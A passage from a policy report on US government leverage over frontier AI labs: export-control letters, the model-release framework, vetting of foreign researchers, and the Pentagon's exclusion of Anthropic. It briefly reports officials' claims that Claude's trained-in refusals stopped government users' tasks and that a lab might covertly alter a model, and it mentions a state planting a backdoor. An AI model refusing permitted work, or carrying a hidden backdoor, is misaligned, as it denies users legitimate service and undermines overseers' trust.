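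In the second letter, Lutnick approved organisations and let all of their foreign employees use Mythos 5, which seems more workable because nobody had to sort those employees by passport. A lab that kept a current list of its most important customers, their owners and what they use the model for could propose such an exemption on the first day. It could also have a licence application ready for BIS's online system. Neither step guarantees a quick answer, but they might shorten a wait like the two weeks Anthropic's listed partners had.

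Even the most precise shutdown would have cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, because it is the kind of foreign user the letter covered. The institute lost access while it was evaluating the two Anthropic models.

### The release framework since June

On 2 June, before the government wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would also get it early. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and an analysis in Just Security argues that it could not have done so without a statute.

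The order did not compel developers to follow its process, but the letter to Anthropic showed that export law could. Kessler told the House hearing that BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if its developer did not follow the order's process.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next model to undergo government review. The company released it to a small group of partners on 26 June and shared their names with the government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. The delay was only 12 days, but OpenAI had wanted to open the model to everyone at once and called the arrangement a short-term step.

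The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It discussed the framework with AI companies at the White House that month, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described strong demand from companies to join the trusted-partner programme and confusion about how it worked. It is unclear whether the organisations in Lutnick's annex automatically belong to the programme. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

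Critics on the left and right describe the result as de facto licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress does so, although it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion by 26 June. They are right about the incentives, since no lab wants to lose its best model three days after launch. But a lab still has no legal duty to wait for approval, and one that released a model without it could challenge any letter that followed.

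As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have issued a general rule on AI models. Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS could publish technical thresholds and use 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the Commerce list. BIS's November rule dealt with rented chips instead. Kessler told the House in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation meant more security. Until BIS publishes a threshold, a lab can only ask officials before launch whether they object to a new model, and try to get the answer in writing.

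## Keeping foreign-national researchers at work under export controls

Under the export rules in force in December 2026, most foreign researchers at a US lab can do most of their work without a licence. A few jobs need one, and the June letter to Anthropic showed that the Commerce Department can extend the requirement to a lab's whole foreign staff in an afternoon. A lab that responded by hiring fewer foreigners would lose many strong candidates and might also break employment law.

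### How many researchers are at stake

*Voices of Innovation*, a brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 70% of 217 leading AI researchers in the United States were "foreign-born or foreign-educated", including 50 from China and 14 from India. People often cite this as the share who are foreign, but it does not measure nationality. CSET listed the 100 most-published and the 100 most-cited AI researchers with US affiliations between 2010 and 2021, along with the 100 who scored highest on an index combining the two. The lists overlapped, which left 217 people. CSET then looked up their backgrounds and where they worked in September 2022.

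CSET had no data on citizenship or visas, which determine who needs an export licence, so that 70% could include an American with a master's degree from Oxford or a naturalised citizen who arrived as a child. About three-quarters of the group held university posts while publishing, and most were late in their careers or retired. The figure is good evidence that American AI depends on immigration, but it does not reliably show how many of a lab's staff are foreign persons.

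MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute, produced the other common source, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which covers authors at the 2022 NeurIPS AI conference. According to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*, 38% of the top researchers at US institutions had first degrees from China, up from 27% in 2019, and 37% had first degrees from the US. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes the 2022 data as a random sample of 867 authors, with a margin of error of 7% for the whole conference and a larger one for subgroups. The one-point lead of Chinese over American degrees is therefore well within the margin of error.

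MacroPolo used the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for origin, which misses some people who grew up abroad. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on Sora, OpenAI's video model. Wang grew up in China but counts as American because he took his first degree at Berkeley. The method also cannot show who has since become a US citizen.

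More recent figures attributed to MacroPolo are doubtful, so the 2022 figures are safer to use. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* credits MacroPolo with finding that 38% of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and similar conferences took first degrees in China, and that 72% of China-educated researchers work in the United States. Both numbers match a "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker* on an archive site where MacroPolo had already announced that it would publish no new work. That version also says that only 16% of top China-educated researchers worked in China in 2019. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that the original tracker, which Sheehan co-wrote, put that share at 37%.

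Sheehan and Zhuang also followed up on 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were working at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and 10 had moved to Chinese ones. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

No frontier lab publishes a breakdown of its staff by nationality. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) points out that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the government might take "targeted immigration or visa actions" against its personnel, but gave no staff count. Visa data offer a partial view. Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (2026) found 219 people approved for H-1B visas at Anthropic since fiscal year 2021. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026)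 reports that certified applications, an early step towards the visa, rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. These counts leave out recent graduates working on student visas and people on O-1 visas for extraordinary ability, and include people who have since left or received green cards.

### Building a technology control plan

A technology control plan is the standard way to keep foreign staff at work around controlled technology. According to Just Security, BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Defence contractors and chipmakers have used such plans for decades. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) quotes an estimate that half of the defence industry's scientists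 and engineers with advanced degrees are foreign-born. Many of them are presumably citizens or permanent residents, so the precedent is less reassuring for a lab that relies on temporary visa holders.

The lab should first sort its assets into four groups: published papers and open code, ordinary unpublished code and weights, technology on the Commerce Control List, and ITAR technical data. It should record the reason for each classification, because someone will have to redo the work when the rules change. Sharing listed technology with foreign staff doesn't always require a licence. For example, BIS left deemed exports out of some of its controls on advanced AI chips, so a lab that designs chips has to check each entry.

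Internal models are harder to classify, because even a model that is not on a control list can produce controlled information. Tests of what a model knows about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are meant to elicit such information. The lab therefore has to treat some activities, as well as some files, as controlled.

The lab can then set access tiers. It should assign permissions by asset rather than by team, because teams change too often and folders are shared between them. A researcher who needs to query an unreleased model does not need permission to copy its weights, and few people need both. Separating the two permissions probably improves security more than any background check, and it helps prevent theft by people of any nationality.

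Just Security proposes three levels of screening. Everyone is checked for export status and against the government's lists of restricted people and organisations. People who query unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests also answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards face something closer to a clearance investigation, based on the government's SEAD 4 guidelines and repeated over time.

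Just Security expects most employees to need only the first-level check. That is plausible across a whole company, including sales and finance staff, but less so for researchers at a frontier lab, many of whom use unreleased models every day. The lab should therefore budget for the second-level check as the norm in research.

AI labs also need different logs from those a defence contractor keeps. A contractor can record who opened a controlled drawing, but a model may generate equivalent information without anyone opening a file. Just Security therefore recommends logging prompts to internal models and their outputs. The lab also has to link each automated agent to the person who started it and to everyone who can read its results. Otherwise, a foreign employee could receive controlled information from a colleague's overnight job, and the log would show only a service account.

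The logs will contain any controlled information the models produced, so only people cleared under the plan to receive that information should be able to read them. This may exclude some engineers who maintain the logging system. Export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years.

Most staff need only short training, mainly on which work is restricted and whom to ask. Evaluation teams need more, including practice in responding when a model unexpectedly produces a weapons procedure. They should stop, avoid pasting the answer into a group chat and call the export officer.

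An audit should test whether the permissions work, for example by having someone try to reach a restricted evaluation from an ordinary researcher's account through a shared notebook or a backup. If the audit finds a breach, the lab can use the logs to work out who received what and decide whether to disclose it to BIS or the State Department. Both agencies treat voluntary disclosure as a reason for leniency.

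### Licences for the jobs that need them

If a researcher's job involves technology that needs a licence for her nationality, the lab applies to BIS for a deemed-export licence. Each application covers one person and includes her CV, which officials use to assess the risk that she will pass the technology on. BIS can make approval conditional on safeguards in the lab's control plan. She has to stay away from the controlled work while she waits. A 1995 executive order gives agencies 90 days to decide an application or refer it upwards, but time spent waiting for further information they have requested doesn't count, so the lab may need several months of other work for her.

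An employer petitioning for an H-1B or O-1 visa must certify whether the job needs an export licence, so the question comes up before the researcher starts work. A lab that leaves this to its immigration lawyers may give the government an answer even though nobody has classified the technology under export rules.

The EAR have exceptions that let nationals of partner countries receive some controlled technology without a licence. According to Just Security, no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, so the lab must apply for a licence for each of them. BIS considers those applications individually.

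The ITAR are much less flexible, because the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that labs may have to keep some employees out of work designed to elicit weapons-related answers, but could let them use the models for everything else. A Chinese researcher could keep working on pretraining and coding agents, for example, but not on testing whether the model can help design a missile.

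A green card solves the problem, but *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) explains that per-country limits can keep Chinese and Indian applicants waiting for years. A lab that wants to keep a Chinese researcher for a decade should start sponsoring her green card in her first year.

ITAR section 126.18 is the rule that comes closest to judging foreign employees by their conduct. Nationality alone does not prohibit access to defence articles under this section. Employers can rely on a security clearance from the host government or screen employees for "substantive contacts" with countries such as China. These contacts include regular travel to the country, continuing ties to its agents or nationals, business relationships, and a home or source of income there.

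Just Security reasonably treats section 126.18 as a model for labs, but a US lab cannot use it as an exemption for its own staff in the United States. The section applies to foreign companies and governments that the State Department has already approved to receive the data. For example, if Google got approval to send technical data to a British subsidiary in London, the subsidiary could use the section to share the data with an Indian engineer it employs there. Google would still need a licence to share the data with an Indian engineer on a work visa in California.

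Copying the contacts test in section 126.18 word for word would also be a mistake. The section presumes that an employee with substantive contacts in China poses a risk, and nearly every Chinese researcher has "continuing contact" with Chinese nationals, such as her parents. A lab that applied the presumption to its whole research staff would come close to banning researchers by nationality. It should give most weight to ties that could lead to diversion, such as a paid post at a Chinese university with military projects, and much less to holidays and family calls.

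### An illustrative example: 1,000 researchers

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 700 are US persons, 100 are Chinese nationals and 200 are other foreign persons, spread evenly across the tiers.

| Tier | Most sensitive access | Researchers | Foreign persons | Screening | Licences and exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Released models and ordinary code | 350 | 105 | Status and lists | None |
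| 2 | Unreleased models | 500 | 150 | The same, plus a contacts review | None |
| 3 | Listed technology or weapons-related evaluations | 100 | 30 | The same as tier 2 | 20 licences, 4 exclusions |
| 4 | Raw weights or the power to disable safeguards | 50 | 15 | Clearance-style vetting | None while the weights stay unlisted |

In tier 3, 60 people work with technology on the Commerce list. Six of them are Chinese and 12 are other foreign persons. If exceptions cover half of those 12, the lab needs 12 licences from BIS, six for the Chinese researchers and six for the others. The other 40 people in the tier run evaluations that might produce ITAR technical data. Eight are foreign persons from countries whose nationals can get ITAR licences, so the lab applies for licences for them. Four are Chinese, and the lab moves them to other work.

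List screening is enough for 350 people, while 600 need a contacts review and 50 need the fullest vetting. At five hours each, the 600 reviews would take one full-time investigator 3,000 hours, or most of two years, which is a modest amount of work for a company of this kind. The licences and exclusions affect 24 researchers, or 8% of the foreign staff.

The result doesn't depend much on how many of the foreign researchers are Chinese. If the lab had 200 Chinese researchers and 100 other foreign persons, it would need 19 licences and exclude eight people. The government's choice of what to control matters far more. If the Commerce Department required a licence for access to the lab's unreleased models, every foreign person in tiers 2 to 4 would need one, and applications would rise from 20 to about 195.

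### Hiring and privacy law

Hiring only US citizens for a lab's sensitive teams is usually illegal. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, an employer may not reject applicants for their citizenship status if they are US citizens, refugees, people with asylum or, in most cases, permanent residents. Export law treats almost exactly the same people as US persons, so it gives the lab no reason to reject them. Section 1324b makes an exception where a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship, which covers jobs that need a security clearance.

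The Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying between 2018 and 2022 and had refused to consider them. According to the complaint, SpaceX had wrongly claimed that under export law it could hire only citizens and permanent residents. SpaceX went to a Texas federal court to challenge the appointment of the department's administrative judges, and the court halted the case that November. The department dropped the suit in February 2025, after the change of administration.

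No judge ruled on whether SpaceX had discriminated, so the case does not establish whether its practices were legal or whether other companies may adopt them. The statute still applies, and rejected applicants can bring complaints themselves. A lab's job advertisements should never use "US citizen" as shorthand. If a role is open to US persons and to anyone who can get an export licence, the advertisement should say so.

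People on temporary visas have less protection because the citizenship provisions do not cover them. A lab may generally decline to sponsor their visas or to apply for export licences. But separate civil-rights law bans discrimination by national origin, so a lab that refused Chinese applicants for jobs that needed no licence would risk a lawsuit. That risk is a good reason to base the depth of vetting on the job and to ask American citizens in tier 4 the same questions as everyone else.

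A lab should keep its export checks separate from its checks on whether new staff may legally work in the United States, using different forms and storing them separately. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had combined the two and had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents.

The same statute protects Americans from employers who prefer visa holders. In 2021 Facebook agreed to pay up to $14.25 million to settle claims that it had reserved jobs for temporary visa holders whom it was sponsoring for green cards. A lab that sponsors its Chinese researchers for green cards early, so that they no longer fall under the licensing system, has to follow the recruitment rules.

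California privacy law makes deeper vetting harder. The Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer hires an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written authorisation and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate.

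Much useful vetting can be done openly, although Lyons has a point about secret intelligence. A lab can ask a researcher about foreign funding, second jobs and travel, and compare her answers with her publications. ICRAA also relaxes its disclosure rules when an employer already suspects misconduct. The law prevents routine covert investigation of people whom nobody suspects. Labs may want that power for the handful of staff who can copy the weights, but it would be excessive for the 500 people in tier 2.

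### The 2026 argument over barring foreign staff

Trump administration officials considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models altogether, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order, according to a report by The Information relayed by Just Security. The letter to Anthropic then had much the same effect at that company for two weeks. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported fears of a wider crackdown on foreign talent. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026).

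A week before the letter, the president had signed a memorandum that took the opposite approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI. These may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum does not require agencies to offer vetting help or labs to accept any help. The deadline fell in early October, and it is unclear how much vetting help any lab has received.

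Public arguments for excluding foreign nationals mostly concern government laboratories. In June, Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee asked the energy secretary to restrict Chinese nationals' access to the national laboratories, which recorded more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the senators cited China's National Intelligence Law, under which the state can demand help from its citizens. They have introduced a bill to limit access, the GATE Act. It does not cover AI companies, but the same reasoning could easily be applied to them.

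The argument is serious because vetting can discover what someone has done but is much worse at predicting what she would do if the police visited her parents. A stolen model also cannot be recovered, so even a small chance of theft may matter more than one researcher's contribution. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

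The Ding case also shows the weakness of relying on nationality. He took files for about a year and avoided detection by pasting text into a notes application on his work laptop and saving it as PDFs. Better monitoring and narrower permissions might have stopped him, and they could also stop an American selling secrets. A nationality ban would not stop bribed citizens or outside hackers.

Opponents of excluding foreign nationals stress that the United States would lose talent. Simon (2026) reports in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* that 83% of Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. Simon favours openness by default, with tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive fields. A ban would push some of these people towards Chinese labs, which can now offer them work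 near the frontier. Kraus adds that China is so close behind that it would get limited benefit from copying American methods. This argument is reasonable for general know-how but weaker for model weights, because a single download would give a thief months of progress.

Measures well short of a ban can also drive people away. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Yao stayed at an American company, so the United States did not lose him. If the same ban applied to every American lab, researchers like him would have to change fields or leave the country.

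Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that a rule like the June order, applied to every lab, would make frontier development unprofitable and perhaps illegal. That seems exaggerated, since a lab could continue the work with its US persons. But in the illustrative lab, a ban would take 300 of 1,000 researchers off frontier models, while the control plan would take four off one kind of evaluation.

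Graded vetting is the better policy for nearly all of these jobs. The exception might be jobs that let someone copy the weights, because one mistake there would do the most harm and there are few enough of these jobs to fill with US persons. Even for those jobs, requiring two people to approve every copy would probably reduce the risk more than replacing a French engineer with an American one.

Government help would be most useful for that top group, because intelligence agencies know things about foreign recruiters that no lab can find out. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access, and that Congress override ICRAA's procedures for defined sensitive jobs. But a researcher could then lose her work because of evidence that neither she nor her employer has seen. Contractors' employees who are refused a clearance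 can appeal, but nobody has announced an equivalent for private vetting. Before acting on the first recommendation, a lab should set up its own appeal process, with a senior person who can ask the agency to reconsider.

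## Judging how much control over its own decisions a lab gives up

A lab that takes government advice on vetting still decides whom to employ. The government's control over the lab's other big decisions ranges from none to a complete veto. Here, a veto means officials can lawfully stop the lab, a condition means the lab may go ahead on terms they set, and leverage means they have no power over the decision itself but can make the lab worse off for it.

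### Six decisions

| Decision | The government's power | Where it comes from | Does it reach a lab without a clearance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the board | Condition for most directors; veto over outside directors and, in effect, the chief executive | NISP rules and mitigation agreements | Rarely, through CFIUS terms |
| Who may invest | Veto over foreign investors; nothing over American ones | CFIUS and the president, with conditions from DCSA | Yes |
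| Whom to hire | Veto over access to classified or controlled material, but not over employment | NISP, EAR and ITAR | Yes, for foreign persons |
| Where to build | Veto over many foreign sites, through the chips; conditions on classified premises at home | EAR and NISP | Yes, abroad |
| Which customers to serve | Veto over foreign customers; leverage over a lab that refuses the government | EAR, ITAR, procurement law and the Defense Production Act | Yes |
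| When to release a model | Leverage, which becomes a veto if Commerce sends a letter | EAR and the White House's voluntary framework | Yes |

A lab's control over its board is the only part of its decision-making that depends mainly on the clearance rules. If the lab gave up classified work, DCSA would no longer have a say over its directors and secure rooms, but nearly all the other restrictions would still apply.

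No official can appoint or dismiss an ordinary commercial director. But if a lab were cleared as a whole and its chief executive could not get a clearance, it would have to replace the chief executive or give up its classified work.

The government's veto over foreign investors is the clearest case of a lab giving up control over its own decisions. The president can block a purchase or order the buyer to sell, on CFIUS's advice, and the statute bars courts from reviewing that decision, though they can still require fair procedure. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company that had to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon won the right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it.

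None of these rules lets the government choose where a lab builds an ordinary data centre in the United States. But exporting advanced chips to many destinations requires a licence, so BIS can stop a project abroad by refusing the licence.

A company can normally turn down a government contract. The exception is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. No court has decided whether the Act also lets the government demand an AI model without its usage limits.

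No statute makes a lab wait for permission to release a model. But the June letter kept two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Rasser wants the government to have an option between doing nothing and a shutdown. The letter could also affect labs that have not received one. In *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), the cloud analyst David Linthicum suggested that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model.

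### Why the leverage is strong

Courts rarely question a decision to refuse a clearance. In the leading case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a Trident submarine base, largely because of his criminal record, and then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the refusal unless Congress explicitly allowed it. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting who might mishandle secrets is the executive branch's job.

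*Egan* concerned one man's clearance, but its reasoning fits a company at least as well. DCSA also has to predict whether a lab will protect secrets, and it applies a test as loose as "unacceptable risk". The main way for a lab to challenge a decision in court is to bring a constitutional claim. In *Webster v. Doe*, also from 1988, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue such claims. A lab that lost its clearance for criticising the president could try to do the same, although lower courts disagree about how far *Egan* blocks these claims.

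A lab that loses its clearance loses its classified revenue, which matters more to some labs than to others. Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, which is small for a company of its size. SpaceX has far more at stake because the government also depends on it for rockets and satellites, and an official unhappy with Grok could threaten that business too.

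### The dispute over Anthropic's usage limits

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026 is the best available evidence of what happens when a lab refuses government demands. The Pentagon used two procurement statutes aimed at sabotage of government computer systems, not a clearance action. DCSA had granted Anthropic's clearance while the disputed usage limits were in force, and the exclusion did not withdraw it.

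These powers go further than revoking a clearance would have. Without a clearance, Anthropic's staff could not have seen classified information, but contractors could have kept running Claude on classified networks, because a lab doesn't need a clearance just to supply a model. Staying out of the clearance system would therefore not have protected the company from these powers.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department told Anthropic that Claude could join the GenAI.mil portal only if the company permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain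 risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is indispensable.

Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even unrelated business. The justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo that Emil Michael dated 2 March. Two days later, after the designation had been signed, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to a deal.

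Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it had no access to deployed models, which the government did not dispute. Government lawyers then argued that the company might secretly alter a future version. Judge Rita Lin found that officials had no articulable reason to expect sabotage and had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. She ruled for the company on free speech, due process and the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252.

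The D.C. Circuit saw the same dispute very differently when it ruled on the second statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Department had ample support for its decision. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and a disagreement about an overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. On free speech, the majority held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

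The wording of the statutes probably explains part of the difference. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, whereas the 2018 Act covers "any person". An American company in a contract dispute fits the second description much more easily. Even so, Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The majority's reasoning should worry other labs. All of them train their models to refuse some requests, so if trained-in refusals and a dispute over contract terms are enough to justify exclusion, the Department could exclude any of them.

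The government also has a serious argument, since commanders need to know in advance what a tool will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Department could simply have stopped buying, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That reply is convincing for the Department's own contracts. It is less convincing for Claude inside contractors' military software, which the Department could not have removed by ending its own purchases. Neither concern justifies Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

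Deference also affected the timing. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample for a forecast, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

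### What the exclusion cost

The damage spread beyond the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, according to evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched from Claude to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains nuclear warheads, ordered Anthropic to stop work.

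Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue. It made these estimates while asking for an injunction, and they were never tested, because on 26 March Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court. Anthropic's very large funding round in May and its November listing show that it could survive the measures that remained.

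The remaining legal restriction was fairly narrow, since contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work, as MeriTalk noted after the first rulings. Cautious customers may go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome included dropping Anthropic's products entirely among the options contractors should assess, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A large contractor may find it easier to ban Claude everywhere than to prove that no engineer used it on a military project.

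### Michael's threat to use export controls

The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that in October 2026 Michael, by then also on the president's "super intelligence" task force, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that do not cooperate with the government.

This threat is more serious than losing a clearance, because export controls apply to every lab and can cover its main commercial product. Michael cannot carry it out himself, but he can argue for it inside the task force, and the Commerce Department can send an is-informed letter on its own.

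A lab suing over export controls would have fewer legal grounds than Anthropic had against the Pentagon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law Judge Lin relied on when she found the designation arbitrary. A lab could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or punished it for speech. Michael's vow might help its case, because it ties the controls to companies' cooperation rather than to the danger of a particular export. Officials' public posts were some of Anthropic's best evidence of retaliation. But the lab's best model might be offline for weeks before a judge ruled.

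Whether officials can justify threatening a lab with export controls depends largely on what cooperation they want. Requiring the lab to let government testers examine a model with dangerous hacking skills is close to the purpose of those controls. Using the threat to make it accept a military contract would be much harder to defend.

Anthropic told prospective investors in October that Commerce's controls might return and that it could face enforcement that its rivals would not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy, whereas a smaller lab with less cash might have decided to keep quiet.

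### How the cloud companies ring-fence classified work

Judging by the large cloud companies, a business can do a lot of classified work without reorganising itself around the government. Amazon and Microsoft run separate clouds for Secret and Top Secret work, which are cut off from the public internet and operated by cleared staff. In the rest of their business, they hire foreign engineers, sell to foreign customers and launch products much as other technology companies do.

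This works because a cloud service is easy to duplicate, so cleared staff can run the government's copy and nothing classified needs to return to the commercial side. Companies still have to watch for shortcuts. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that engineers in China were helping to maintain Microsoft's cloud systems for the Pentagon, supervised by American "digital escorts" who often lacked the skills to check their work. Microsoft ended the practice within days. Those systems held sensitive unclassified data, but a lab could easily make the same mistake if only its commercial engineers understood the model.

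Claude Gov was a fairly good ring-fence of this kind for Anthropic, with looser usage terms than the company's commercial models. Its monitoring system scored the risk of prompts but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

Ring-fencing the deployed copy did not protect Anthropic, because the Department's final argument was about what the company might train into the next version. The government also did not distinguish between the two product lines. Its lawyers repeatedly cited an incident in which Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although that agency had been using the commercial model.

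If a lab's government and public models share a training run, a ring-fence is likely to fail in four situations. One is when classified material enters the shared run, because the public model might then reproduce it.

A lab can also give up control when the customer wants changes that cannot be made after the original training run. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and tuning a government copy costs $20 million. A $200 million contract more than pays for the tuning. But if the customer wants different data in the original run, training a separate model would cost five times the value of the contract. The lab would then be tempted to make the change in the model it sells to everyone.

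A ring-fenced subsidiary also gives a lab no protection if the government restricts the underlying model, as it did in June with the one behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Finally, the lab may come to depend so heavily on the government's money, computing power or goodwill that officials can influence the commercial model without any legal right to do so.

A lab can reduce these risks by making the government's copy only after the shared run has finished, and by giving the customer the right to test and reject each new version. The contract should also say that the customer has no claim on how the lab trains its public models. These terms would not stop an official from sending an export-control letter, but they would make it easier for the lab to refuse informal requests.

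### Proposals to put whole labs under security rules

Some people think a ring-fence protects the wrong thing, because a lab's most valuable secret may be its commercial model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for this view in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024. He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks, researchers working in secure rooms, and strict vetting with security clearances. He also expected the government to take over the most advanced work by 2027 or 2028, in a project he compared to building the atomic bomb. As of December 2026, the labs are still private companies, and the government's June memorandum only offers security help to those that want it.

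Later proposals mostly leave the labs in private hands. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) compared the labs to private nuclear facilities and argued that disclosure rules could not protect them from Chinese espionage. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants labs to be able to reach Security Level 5, a standard meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. Its plan covers hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations, with help from the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) argued that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision.

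The economic case for making security compulsory is strong. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* points out that a lab bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its systems. A foreign state could plant a backdoor for use in a war without hurting the lab's peacetime profits. A lab that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that don't. Voluntary commitments are unlikely to solve either problem.

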